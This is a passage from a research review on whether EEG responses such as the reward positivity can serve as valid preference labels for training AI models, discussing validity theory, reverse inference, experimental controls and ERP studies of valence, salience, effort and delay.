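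Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid or invalid. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a decoder's scores correlate 0.6 with surprise in a set of statements where surprise and agreement are unrelated, then at least 36% of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to agreement, and agreement's share is at most 64%. If the scores also correlate 0.5 with a good measure of agreement, a tentative lower bound for agreement's share is 25%.

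In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that validity depends on causation rather than correlation. They define a test as valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. For EEG, this means that a change in whether the reader agrees must change the signal. Agreement may also fail the requirement that the attribute exist, because rejecting a wrong date, an offensive joke and a bad recipe may have no brain state in common.

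The causal condition can still be too lenient. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, points out that if any causal influence is enough, a valid measure of an attribute's effects is also a valid measure of the attribute, however indirect those effects are. Disagreeable statements often surprise people, and surprise changes the EEG. A pure surprise signal would then count as a measure of disagreement, although it would also respond to surprising truths and miss falsehoods that the reader expected. Requiring a signal to respond to every change in agreement and to nothing else would be too strict, because the same standard would disqualify even the best intelligence tests. Larroulet Philippi concludes that how selective a measure must be depends on its intended use.

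### Convergent, discriminant and incremental evidence

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for testing construct validity. Researchers measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Different measures of the same attribute should correlate with each other (convergent evidence), and more strongly than they do with measures of other attributes (discriminant evidence).

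Campbell and Fiske found that many published tests failed. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure both traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores. Much of the correlation between the ratings came from the rating method. EEG has the same weakness, because drowsiness or a loose electrode can alter every score from a headset at once. A decoder's scores for agreement and surprise might therefore correlate more strongly with each other than either does with what people report.

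In *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state*, Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015) recommend seeking convergent evidence by comparing brain signals with behavior, self-reports and knowledge of the situation. A study of agreement could compare the signal with a true-or-false choice, a confidence rating, and a survey of each person's opinions from several weeks earlier. The survey is especially useful because nothing that happens during the recording can affect it.

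Discriminant evidence requires that the signal stay the same when surprise, effort or arousal changes and agreement does not. Asking readers how surprised they were and controlling statistically for their ratings often fails to rule out surprise, for a reason Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rose with the temperature but had no other connection. The correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33, because a single rating is a noisy measure. In 10,000 repetitions, the false link remained 92% of the time. Larger samples make the problem worse, since even a small leftover correlation becomes statistically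 significant. A one-question rating of surprise is just as noisy, so an apparent link between EEG and agreement could remain after the correction even if the EEG tracked only surprise.

Incremental evidence concerns whether EEG adds anything to information that is easier to collect. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to Sechrest, who proposed in 1963 that any test meant for practical use should improve on predictions from routinely collected data. For a conversational model, such data include the text of the answers, mouse activity, the user's response time and, with a webcam, gaze.

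Chang and colleagues reached 64% accuracy with mouse and gaze data, which gives a rough baseline. This figure is probably too high, because they selected the 50 most useful features using the same data they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%. An EEG study that reports 60% accuracy against a chance level of 50% has therefore not shown that EEG works better than mouse and gaze data. Even a real improvement over the baseline would not show that the signal measures agreement, because a measure of boredom could also improve the prediction.

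### From signal back to disagreement

A typical experiment presents statements that people reject and finds that a brain response becomes larger. This gives the probability of the signal given disagreement. Someone using a decoder needs the reverse, the probability of disagreement given the signal. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, warns against confusing the two. Concluding from a brain response that a particular mental process took place is called reverse inference, and its strength follows from Bayes' rule. With D for disagreement and S for a detected signal,

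P(D|S) = P(S|D) P(D) / [P(S|D) P(D) + P(S|not D) P(not D)]

Suppose 20% of answers provoke disagreement, and the signal follows 70% of those answers and 30% of the rest. Of 1,000 answers, 200 would provoke disagreement, and the signal would follow 140 of them. It would also follow 240 of the other 800. Only 140 of the 380 signals, or 37%, would follow disagreement, so labeling an answer "bad" whenever the signal appears would be wrong 63% of the time.

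The absence of a signal is more informative. It occurs with 620 answers, and readers disagree with only 60 of them, or about 10%.

The same decoder looks much better in a laboratory where half the statements provoke disagreement, because 70% of its detections are correct there. If only 5% of a good model's answers provoke disagreement, the figure falls to 11%. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) makes a related point, that the starting probability is always specific to a task. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the example with 20% disagreement, the decoder is right about 70% of answers, while a program that labeled every answer "agree" would be right about 80%.

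Poldrack's example concerns Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that many researchers associate with language. In a database of brain-imaging results, part of this region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. If the probability that language is involved starts at 50%, activity there raises it to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. They increase by the same factor for a signal that follows 70% of the answers a person disagrees with and 30% of the others. If people disagree with 20% of answers, the second rate would have to fall from 30% to about 2% before nine in ten detections meant disagreement. More sensitive equipment will not lower it that far if the signal also responds to surprise.

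### Crossing agreement with expectation

High accuracy on natural text cannot show whether a decoder measures agreement or surprise, because in ordinary reading people tend to be surprised by statements they disagree with. Suppose a reader agrees with 80 of 100 statements and finds eight of those surprising, but disagrees with the other 20 and finds 15 of them surprising. A device that perfectly detected surprise, and only surprise, would classify 87 of the 100 correctly if it labeled every surprising statement as a disagreement and the rest as agreements.

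Researchers can separate agreement from expectation by varying the source of each statement, so that agreement and disagreement are each expected half the time. A vegetarian agrees that eating meat is wrong, and would expect to read it in a leaflet from an animal-welfare charity but not in one from a butchers' association. The expectations reverse for the claim that eating meat is fine. Meat-eaters who read the same leaflets disagree where the vegetarians agree. Each sentence then appears in all four combinations of agreement and expectation, so its length, vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the result. Researchers should still show the source when they ask readers whether they agree, because some readers will trust the butchers less.

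The table shows how large the response should be in each condition if the signal measures only one thing. The first column is for a signal that grows with disagreement, and would be reversed for one that grows with agreement.

| Reader's reaction | Agreement signal | Surprise signal | Salience signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, as expected | Small | Small | Small |
| Agrees, unexpectedly | Small | Large | Large |
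| Disagrees, as expected | Large | Small | Large |
| Disagrees, unexpectedly | Large | Large | Largest |

Henson (2006) calls this kind of reasoning forward inference. Rival theories predict different patterns of brain activity, and the experiment shows which pattern occurs, so researchers don't have to guess a mental process from a single response.

Salience, or how strongly an event draws attention, is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a signal that mixed disagreement with surprise would produce the same pattern as salience. Researchers can tell the two apart by adding statements that readers passionately agree with, which should evoke a large salience response but no disagreement response. If the signal is the signed prediction error from the previous section, it should differ between agreement and disagreement when these are unexpected, but hardly at all when they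 are expected.

The design also allows a strict test of a decoder. The researcher trains it on expected agreement and unexpected disagreement, as in ordinary reading, and tests it on unexpected agreement and expected disagreement. Accuracy should stay above 50% if the decoder uses agreement, but fall below 50% if it uses surprise, because it will then label unexpected agreement as disagreement.

*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* discusses the limits of forward inference. All the theories under comparison may be wrong, and something else may have produced the pattern. For example, people may read more slowly and with more effort when they reject a statement. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing statements that took equal time to read, or by adding difficulty as another factor.

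### Controls for a decoding study

Even with a crossed design, a decoder can succeed without measuring agreement. The final test should use people and statements absent from training. If a statement appears in both sets, the decoder may recognize it by its length or rhythm and repeat the label that most readers gave it. A system that each user calibrates does not have to work on new people, but its test data should come from a later session. Brouwer and colleagues describe an experiment in which workload alternates between four five-minute blocks. If researchers divide one-second samples at random between training and testing, many test samples will resemble training samples simply because they were recorded within seconds of each other. Researchers also have to choose features and settings without looking at the test data.

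Decoders that receive text as well as EEG need a further check. The researcher keeps each text and its label but replaces the EEG with the same person's recording from another item, then trains and tests the decoder again. If accuracy stays the same, it came from the text. Retraining is necessary because a decoder trained on the original pairs of text and EEG may do badly on swapped pairs merely because they are unfamiliar.

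Researchers must remove as much eye and muscle activity from the recording as possible. Readers who doubt a line may look back at it or frown, and both actions produce voltages that EEG picks up. Brouwer and colleagues warn that high-frequency differences at the front of the head probably come from muscles, so an apparent measure of mental state may only reflect frowning. No cleaning method is perfect, so researchers should also train a second decoder on only the eye and muscle signals. If it does as well as the EEG decoder, the study has found no evidence that brain activity contributed.

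The button press is another risk, because if the left hand always means "disagree", a decoder can detect preparation to move that hand instead of disagreement. Leaving out the last fraction of a second before the press may not be enough, since planning can begin earlier. It is safer to show which button means what only after the EEG window ends, and to randomize the assignment on each trial.

### Usefulness without a pure measure

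A developer might reply that it doesn't matter what the signal measures as long as the labels help. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example did not need to know what the block test measured, and Larroulet Philippi's argument about purposes also supports this reply.

Brouwer and colleagues accept a version of this reply. When air traffic controllers are busy, they move their arms more, talk more and have more information on their screens. All of this affects the EEG, so a decoder can estimate workload in that control room even if it mostly detects movement. It will work as long as workload and these activities are linked in the same way in training and in use. It may not work in another job. Nobody should describe it as measuring mental effort, and counting button presses might work as well.

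These conditions are easiest to meet for a person who cannot speak or move and wants an image generator to try again. The decoder serves one person on one task, a mistake results in one extra image, and few easier signals are available. Surprise could work as a substitute for dissatisfaction if the two usually occur together for that person.

Showing that a brain signal measures agreement is much harder when developers train a model on the resulting labels, because training changes the answers that people read. A link between surprise and disagreement in the old answers may not hold for the new ones, so the developer would have to check the decoder against ordinary ratings after each round. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those ratings could serve as a check, although the people who leave them may not react like everyone else.

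## Does the reward positivity separate good from bad, or only expected from unexpected?

Psychologists have tested the reward positivity with a crossed design like the one just described, using money and electric shocks instead of statements. Earlier experiments had shown that the component depends on expectations, but had not established whether it responds to good outcomes specifically or to any outcome that stands out. The difference matters for preference labels because an insulting or alarming answer can stand out as much as a brilliant one.

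### Why money is not enough

In many experiments on the reward positivity, participants win money on some trials and nothing on others. *Monetary Incentives Modulate Feedback-related Brain Activity* separates motivational valence, which is whether an event is good or bad, from motivational salience, which is high for both rewards and punishments and low for neutral events. A win has higher valence and higher salience than a non-win, so either could explain why wins evoke a more positive voltage.

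A possible shock that doesn't happen can separate these two explanations. If a person has an even chance of a shock and a symbol then shows that none is coming, the news is good, but it also means that nothing striking will happen. For the signed prediction error, money counts as +1, a shock as −1 and nothing as 0. For the salience prediction error, money and shocks both count as +1, so it is positive when either arrives and negative when either fails to arrive. The unsigned prediction error is the size of the signed one.

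| Outcome, at even odds | Signed prediction error | Salience prediction error | Unsigned prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money fails to arrive | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shock arrives | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shock fails to arrive | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Surprise alone cannot explain the reward positivity, because wins and losses in an even gamble are equally unexpected but evoke different responses. The serious alternative to the signed account is therefore that the reward positivity reflects a salience prediction error. Many papers call this error "unsigned" because it ignores the difference between good and bad, but it makes different predictions from pure surprise.

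Stewardson and Sambrook argue in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials* that money is only ever attractive in itself. It is unclear whether losing it is the arrival of something bad or the removal of something good, so the salience account makes no firm prediction about monetary losses. Shocks, loud noises and bad tastes avoid this problem.

### Feared events that fail to happen

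Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The feedback-related negativity signals salience prediction errors, not reward prediction errors*, used money in one session and electric shocks in another. Participants made no choices. On each trial, one cue showed them how likely the outcome was, and a second cue showed whether it would happen. The dominant theory located the signal at the front and centre of the scalp, 230 to 270 ms after the second cue. The voltage there was more negative when money unexpectedly failed to arrive than when it unexpectedly arrived, as both accounts predict. It was also more negative when a shock unexpectedly failed to arrive than when one unexpectedly arrived, which is the opposite of what the signed account predicts.

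The two sessions also differed in timing. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, point out that participants in such experiments receive shocks immediately but money only afterwards. The delay could weaken the response to money, but it does not explain why the response to shocks would be reversed. Soder and Potts also found the same reversal with blasts of noise.

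*Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* (Hird, El-Deredy and colleagues, 2018) replaced money with a pleasant taste and shocks with an unpleasant one, matched for how much people liked or disliked them. Unlike money, both tastes are things the body responds to directly. Good news about the pleasant taste evoked the more positive response, as usual, but the pattern reversed for the unpleasant taste. No response at the front and centre of the scalp met the requirements for a signed prediction error covering both tastes. However, a response peaking at 285 ms did meet the requirements for a prediction error about the unpleasant taste alone, so the study doesn't support a pure salience account either.

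Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a similar reversal with money alone. Fifteen people saw a pie chart of the odds, followed by a win, no win, a loss or no loss. Between 200 and 320 ms after the outcome, the voltage at the front of the head averaged 2.07 µV for wins and losses and 0.32 µV when nothing was won or lost. It was 1.08 µV more positive for winning than for not winning, and 2.42 µV more positive for losing than for avoiding a loss. Huang and Yu conclude that the signal reflects whether an outcome is more or less than expected, rather than better or worse.

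Another of their results fits neither account. Outcomes with 30% odds evoked a voltage 1.25 µV more negative than outcomes with 70% odds, whether or not participants won or lost money. A salience prediction error should have made the response to rare wins and losses more positive. Perhaps there was also a separate response to surprise, though an experiment with 15 people could easily have missed the pattern that the salience account predicts. The stakes were also low, and Huang and Yu paid participants according to one randomly chosen trial, which weakens brain responses to money, according to research that Stewardson and Sambrook cite.

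*Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) provides less direct evidence because it used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen over seconds and can't isolate a response at 250 ms. Thirty people predicted whether money or a shock would come, and then learned whether they were right. When they were wrong, several regions responded more strongly to learning that the event would happen than to learning that it wouldn't, for both money and shocks. No region showed a signed prediction error for both money and shocks.

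The strongest of these responses came from the fusiform gyrus, which processes visual information. Participants saw an all-blue disc when the event was coming and an all-grey disc when it was not, so a region that responded more to blue would have produced the same result. Gu and colleagues found no salience signal in the anterior cingulate cortex or the striatum (part of the basal ganglia), the two regions researchers most often name as sources of the reward positivity. Parts of both were more active after expected outcomes than after unexpected ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that the reward positivity measures salience.

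### Shocks that follow a choice

Heydari (2015), in *Feedback Related Negativity*, adapted the experiment by Talmi and colleagues into a guessing task. Participants moved through a virtual T-shaped maze. In one condition they learned whether they would receive money, and in the other whether they would receive a small shock. This time the response was more positive when no shock was coming than when one was, as the signed account predicts. The response also seemed to come later for news about shocks than for news about money.

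Mulligan and Hajcak found the same with 41 students in *The electrocortical response to rewarding and aversive feedback*. Participants picked one of two doors, and half of the picks turned out well. In one version they won 50 cents or lost 25, and in the other they escaped a shock or received one. Good outcomes evoked 17.7 µV on average and bad ones 13.2 µV, with no significant difference between the two versions. A decomposition of the recordings gave the same result, with no similar component that was larger for shocks than for safety.

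This experiment has a weakness like the one in the fMRI study. In both versions, a green upward arrow meant good news and a red downward arrow meant bad news, so a response to the arrows, or to what people have learned to associate with them, would look like a response to value. Since every outcome had even odds, the experiment also could not show whether the response grew with surprise.

*Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli* (Stewardson and Sambrook, 2021) compared responses to a physically identical shock when it was good news and when it was bad news. Forty-four students chose between two patterns and then received a shock, which was either small or medium on low-stakes trials and either medium or large on high-stakes trials. The medium shock was bad news on low-stakes trials and good news on high-stakes ones, and it evoked a more positive voltage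 when it was good news. Under a salience account, the voltage should have been more positive on low-stakes trials, where the medium shock was stronger than expected.

The difference started and ended earlier than the usual reward positivity, so it may include other processes. People waiting for a possible large shock are also probably tenser than people waiting for a small one, which could affect their response. Still, salience alone does not easily explain the result, and neither the colour of a symbol nor the strength of the shock can explain it.

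### Overlapping responses

Experiments can disagree like this if the brain produces both kinds of response at nearly the same time, because an electrode records only their sum. Depending on the size of each response, the sum can look like either one, or like a third that does not exist.

*Principal components analysis of reward prediction errors in a reinforcement learning task* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2016) explains how an overlapping salience response could mislead researchers. Suppose a signed response is −2 µV for a very bad outcome, −1 µV for a slightly bad one, +1 µV for a slightly good one and +2 µV for a very good one. Suppose also that a salience response adds 1 µV whenever the outcome is very good or very bad. The electrode then records −1, −1, +1 and +3 µV. A researcher would conclude that the brain distinguishes degrees of good but not degrees of bad, although the signed response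 varies with both. This casts some doubt on the evidence that only good outcomes evoke the reward positivity.

Sambrook and Goslin's 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies found signs of both value and salience in the same period. Responses to good and bad outcomes differed from about 150 to 400 ms after feedback. From 240 to 340 ms, the difference also depended on the size of the prediction error, as a signed response requires. In the 27 studies that supplied individual participants' data, the average difference had the expected direction in every study, and responses to good outcomes were 2.16 µV more positive overall. That is a large effect for averaged recordings, but with 10 µV of noise on each trial, a decoder using only this voltage would classify about 54% of single trials correctly.

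In the 2016 study, 87 students chose between two keys and saw an outcome after each choice. Some saw numbers from 23 to 82. High numbers brought them closer to winning £2 in half of the blocks and to losing £2 in the other half, so every number was sometimes good and sometimes bad. The other students saw a one or a six, with odds that varied between blocks. The researchers calculated the prediction error on each trial and correlated its size with the voltage, separately for good and bad surprises.

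For most of the 700 ms after the outcome, larger surprises, good or bad, made the voltage more positive. At about 330 ms, only larger good surprises did. Sambrook and Goslin used principal components analysis, which splits a recording into a few underlying waveforms. One waveform resembled the reward positivity and grew with the size of good surprises but not bad ones. It accounted for only 5% to 6% of the variation in how voltage depended on surprise. A slower, later waveform, which grew with the size of both good and bad surprises, accounted for 31% to 44%.

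The usual difference between EEG responses to good and bad outcomes at 300 ms combined the waveform that tracked the size of good surprises with an earlier salience response that was somewhat stronger for good outcomes. No waveform tracked the size of bad surprises alone. If the same holds for a model's answers, this part of the EEG could help distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, but not a disappointing answer from a harmful one.

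In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) analysed individual trials instead of averages. Thirty-two people pressed a button when they thought a light had finished circling a ring, and won or lost points depending on their accuracy. The computer adjusted the margin for error so that they won about 83% of the time in easy blocks and 18% in hard ones. Wins were therefore surprising in hard blocks, and losses were surprising in easy ones.

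When Hoy and colleagues analysed wins and losses together, they found a strong signed prediction error at the front of the head, peaking at 216 ms. When they analysed the two outcomes separately, they found that bigger surprises after losses made the voltage at the front of the head more negative, mainly through rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second. After wins, bigger surprises made the voltage more positive, most strongly towards the back of the head at about 312 ms, and in slower rhythms of 1 to 4 cycles per second. They conclude that the signed response is an artefact of two overlapping responses, each of which depends only on the size of the surprise.

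A formula shows how two such responses can imitate a signed one. With δ as the signed prediction error, the recorded voltage is roughly

a × max(δ, 0) − b × max(−δ, 0)

The first term is the response after wins and the second is the response after losses. If a and b are equal, the expression equals aδ, which is what a single signed response would produce. The "artefact" therefore concerns how the brain produces the signal, and a decoder could still tell wins from losses in this experiment because the responses to them differed.

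The frontal response can follow either losses or wins, depending on the task. Hoy and colleagues suggest that it appears when people need to change what they are doing. In the timing task, that usually means after a loss. In other experiments, it has followed unexpected wins, which may show that the rules have changed. A reader might produce the same response on learning that a model's better plan makes an afternoon's work unnecessary, and a decoder trained on losses would label that answer bad.

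EEG and stated judgment also diverged in this experiment. On 12% of trials, participants saw a neutral display that gave no points. It replaced a likely win in easy blocks and a likely loss in hard blocks. The frontal response to the display peaked earlier when a win had been likely, but a survey afterwards found no difference in how participants interpreted the neutral displays from the two kinds of block.

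### Choosing and watching

Participants only watched in the experiments where the response to shocks, noise or tastes reversed, but they made choices in the experiments that found a signed response to shocks. Stewardson and Sambrook noticed this pattern and proposed that choosing adds a strong response to value, on top of an earlier and weaker response to salience that occurs whether people choose or only watch. The table uses invented voltages to show what this predicts. Each number is the response to good news minus the response to bad news. The value response is 1 µV at 240 ms and 2 µV at 300 ms, and the salience response is 1 µV at 240 ms only.

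| Setting | Difference at 240 ms | Difference at 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, for money | 1 + 1 = 2 µV | 2 µV |
| Choosing, to avoid noise | 1 − 1 = 0 µV | 2 µV |
| Watching, for money | 1 µV | 0 µV |
| Watching, with noise | −1 µV | 0 µV |

With noise, the bad outcome is the more striking one, so the effect of salience opposes the effect of value. The difference between good and bad should therefore appear later for noise than for money when people choose, and reverse when they watch. Heydari found a delayed response to shocks, which fits this prediction, but Mulligan and Hajcak found that the response to shocks peaked 45 ms earlier than the response to money.

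Stewardson and Sambrook tested all four settings on the same 45 people, with 300 trials in each. The outcomes were two pence, with the sound of a cash till, or a 700 ms burst of unpleasant noise. An abstract symbol signalled each outcome, and the researchers varied the symbols' meanings between participants so that their appearance could not explain the result. When choosing, participants pressed one of two keys, and the better key led to the good outcome 60% of the time. When watching, they saw the good symbol on 55% of trials. To keep them attentive, the researchers occasionally asked about the last symbol and fined them ten pence for errors.

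When people chose, good news evoked a more positive voltage than bad news for both money and noise. The difference was significant from 210 to 270 ms for money and from 270 to 320 ms for noise, which came later, as Stewardson and Sambrook had predicted. When people watched, the difference remained for money, from 220 to 260 ms, but noise showed no significant difference in either direction. The effect of choosing depended on whether the outcome was money or noise (p = 0.024).

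The weak point is that this experiment found no reversal. Stewardson and Sambrook suggest that a faint value response remained while people watched and cancelled out the salience response. This is plausible, but the same cancellation should have occurred in the four earlier experiments with passive participants, which did find a reversal. The best evidence for a salience response in this experiment is that, while people watched, the difference between good and bad news was significantly smaller for noise than for money (p = 0.013). Weaker processing of value while watching could also explain part of this result.

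The size of the surprise had no measurable effect on the reward positivity. A later response, from 370 to 570 ms and towards the back of the head, grew with how much better than expected the outcome was. Stewardson and Sambrook suggest that the brain may first classify an outcome as good or bad and only then register how good it is.

### Someone who only reads

A person reading a model's answer is more like the participants who watched than those who chose. Harada and Oseki's participants read sentences they had not asked for, and Zhang and colleagues' participants judged images for prompts the experiment supplied. Even if writing a question counts as an action, the answer may take seconds to appear and minutes to read. According to Stewardson and Sambrook, Weinberg and colleagues found in 2012 that a delay between action and outcome largely eliminates the difference between EEG responses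 to good and bad outcomes.

Suppose someone asks whether a mole looks dangerous. If their EEG response while reading mainly reflects salience, an alarming answer will evoke a more positive voltage than a reassuring one. A decoder calibrated on ordinary requests, where useful answers are more striking than useless ones, would then label the alarming answer "good", whether or not it was correct. Tests on ordinary requests would not reveal this problem, so a developer would also have to test striking answers that are unwelcome and answers that are welcome because they report nothing wrong.

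The value response may not disappear completely when people only read. *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors* (2014) describes an earlier version of Sambrook and Goslin's task in which participants made no choices. Better-than-expected outcomes still evoked a response that followed their value between 275 and 310 ms. People's aims also matter, as Cavanagh and Holroyd's theory implies. Stewardson and Sambrook describe an experiment by Gu, Liu and colleagues (2020) in which the usual difference between responses to good and bad outcomes reversed for monetary losses when participants were told to concentrate on making correct predictions. The usual difference returned when they were told to concentrate on reward.

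A developer could give users a more active role by letting them choose between two approaches before the model writes the answer. This might strengthen the value response, but the choice would already be an explicit preference label.

The experiments fairly firmly support the view that the reward positivity separates good outcomes from bad ones when people have just made a choice. Four experiments with shocks or noise found this, and their different designs make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Pure surprise cannot explain these results, and Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap shrinks with learning also counts against a pure salience account. It is less certain whether one signed response or several overlapping responses produce the difference, and the predicted response-outcome model may still describe the frontal response to unexpected events. The evidence that the reward positivity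 scales from very bad to very good outcomes is weak, since the clearest effects of outcome size appear only for good outcomes.

The direction of the response is unreliable in people who only watch. It reversed in four experiments with unpleasant outcomes and disappeared in a fifth. Choosing may be what makes the difference, but the only evidence is comparisons between laboratories and one direct test with a modest result, so this explanation could be wrong. Until there are more direct tests, we can't take a more positive response in a reader to mean that the reader likes the answer, even on average. The size of the response is also a doubtful guide to feeling in general, because Stewardson and Sambrook note that it correlates poorly with how people say they feel.

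## How do effort, arousal and attention change these signals?

Two people can show different brain responses to the same, equally unexpected good news because one worked harder for it, waited longer or had more at stake. Some of these influences change from minute to minute, while others are differences between people that last for years. Either kind can change a preference label even when the reader's opinion of the answer stays the same.

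### Effort

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that effort enlarges the reward positivity, because people who have worked hard for something convince themselves that it was worth it. Other theories predict a smaller reward positivity, because effort makes the same reward seem less valuable.

In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues (2020) compared two groups of young adults, 82 people in all. Both groups judged numbers in blocks of ten. The easy group applied one rule throughout a block, such as deciding whether each number was odd or even. The hard group switched between two rules depending on each number's colour. After each block, an arrow showed a gain of 40 cents or a loss of 20, almost at random. EEG responses to gains and losses differed by 1.53 µV in the hard group and 1.61 µV in the easy group, so effort had practically no effect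 on this difference (Cohen's d = 0.02, or 0.02 standard deviations).

The hard task may not have been hard enough, since participants rated its difficulty at 4.56 on a seven-point scale, against 3.70 for the easy one. Within the hard group, people who found the task more difficult showed a larger difference between their brain responses to gains and losses (r = 0.31, p = 0.023), which Harmon-Jones and colleagues take as partial support for dissonance theory. But these people also made more mistakes, so they may have expected fewer gains and found each one more surprising. The evidence for this explanation is also weak, because accuracy did not correlate significantly with the brain response.

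In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, Zheng and Tang (2026) varied effort much more widely, and within each person. Forty students pressed a button with the little finger of their weaker hand. The required number of presses ranged from 10% to 90% of what they could manage in six seconds, and the possible reward ranged from 0.2 to 1 yuan. Students worked for their own reward in half of the trials and for a stranger's in the other half, and half of the successful efforts paid out. When the possible reward was large and the money was for the student, more effort tended to make the response more positive (slope 0.42, p = 0.056). When a large reward was for the stranger, more effort made the response less positive (slope −0.63, p = 0.004). Effort had no measurable effect when the reward was small.

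The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Harmon-Jones and colleagues measured the difference between gains and losses, which cancels anything that shifts both responses equally. Zheng and Tang's slopes describe the voltage averaged over trials that paid and trials that did not, so they show only that effort changed the response to outcomes in general. A third experiment, *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia*, found that effort made the response less sensitive to the size of the reward. The response grew with the reward, with a slope of 0.78 after little effort but only 0.30 after a lot.

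The result for strangers' money complicates calibrating a decoder on paid raters, because a rater works through a difficult answer for a company's benefit, while a user does so for their own. Reading is very different from pressing a button, but if the finding carries over to reading, the same effort would push the rater's and the user's signals in opposite directions.

### Arousal, relevance and stakes

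The P300 and the late positive potential are sensitive to relevance and emotional intensity, which is a problem because these responses are hard to separate from the reward positivity. Zheng and Tang, for example, measured the reward positivity from 300 to 400 ms after the outcome and the P300 from 300 to 440 ms after the sign that an effort had succeeded. They used electrodes at the front and centre of the head for the reward positivity and further back for the P300, but this helps only partly because voltages spread across the scalp.

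Their experiment also shows that relevance can change the P300 when the message stays the same. Before students learned whether they had won, a tick confirmed that they had pressed the button often enough. The P300 to this tick grew with the effort needed to earn it (slope 0.72, p < 0.001), with no significant difference between working for oneself and working for a stranger.

Subtracting the P300 to remove the effect of attention would also remove some information about value. In a 2005 experiment by Hajcak, Holroyd, Moser and Simons, with 17 participants and 12 more in a second version, the early response depended only on whether an outcome was good, and the P300 only on whether it was expected. *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication in 13 laboratories, with a plan for 25 participants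 in each. People learned their odds of winning and then guessed which of four doors hid a prize. Both responses depended on both factors, and the P300 was larger for wins.

The best-known effect of stakes is on the ERN, as Gehring and colleagues showed by comparing speed and accuracy. Saunders and Inzlicht (2020), in *Assessing and adjusting for publication bias*, cite supporting work from 2005 by Hajcak, Moser and colleagues, and describe an experiment in which punishing errors raised healthy people's ERNs to about the level seen in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. General pressure may matter less than the consequences of a particular mistake. *The Impact of Test Anxiety and Cognitive Stress on Error-Related Brain Activity* reports no significant change in the ERN after a stressful, exam-like situation, though this does not rule out a small effect.

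For someone who only reads, stakes are more likely to affect the response to the outcome. When the students in Zheng and Tang's study worked for themselves, a larger possible reward made the voltage more positive both when they won (slope 0.75) and when they did not (slope 0.46). By analogy, a question about whether a mushroom is edible could evoke a more positive voltage than a question about a film, whether the answer is good or bad. A decoder with a fixed threshold would then label more answers "good" because the questions were important.

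### A person's own prediction

People often know how well they have done before anyone tells them. A darts player who lets go too early expects to miss and isn't surprised by it. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021) tested whether such knowledge changes the response to feedback. Forty people learned to press a button at a certain interval after a tone. After each press, they marked on a scale how early or late they thought they had been, then how sure they were, before seeing the true result.

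Over nearly 10,000 trials, the early response to feedback depended on whether the result was better or worse than the person had just predicted (slope 1.43, p < 0.001). Once the analysis included this prediction, the actual size of the error had no significant effect. Higher confidence enlarged the P3a, the frontal part of the P300 (slope 0.97, p < 0.001), but did not measurably change the early response. The P3a was also larger when the prediction was further off. Both effects fit a response to surprise, because a wrong prediction is more surprising to someone who was sure of it.

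Suppose a programmer notices, just after sending a question, that it names the wrong file. The programmer now expects a useless answer, so getting one evokes little EEG response. The same answer might evoke a strong response in a colleague who hadn't noticed the mistake. A developer could not correct for this by tracking the quality of the model's earlier answers, because the programmer's expectation changed within seconds, for a reason unrelated to the model.

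### Delay and fatigue

In *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback* (Weber and Bellebaum, 2024), 20 people chose between symbols with different odds of reward. Feedback came after one second for 300 of each person's choices and after seven seconds for another 300. With the one-second delay, the voltage was 1.03 µV more positive for good feedback than for bad, but with the seven-second delay the difference was only 0.19 µV and not significant. Unexpected good feedback still evoked a more positive voltage than expected good feedback at both delays.

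Röhlinger, Vahedi and Bellebaum (2026), in *Links Between Altered Feedback Learning and Symptoms of Depression*, tested the same two delays in a larger experiment with 45 people and found a milder effect. The difference between good and bad feedback fell by 29%, from 2.59 to 1.85 µV, but was still clear. The overall voltage was lower after the long delay in the first experiment and higher in the second. Developers therefore have no standard correction to apply.

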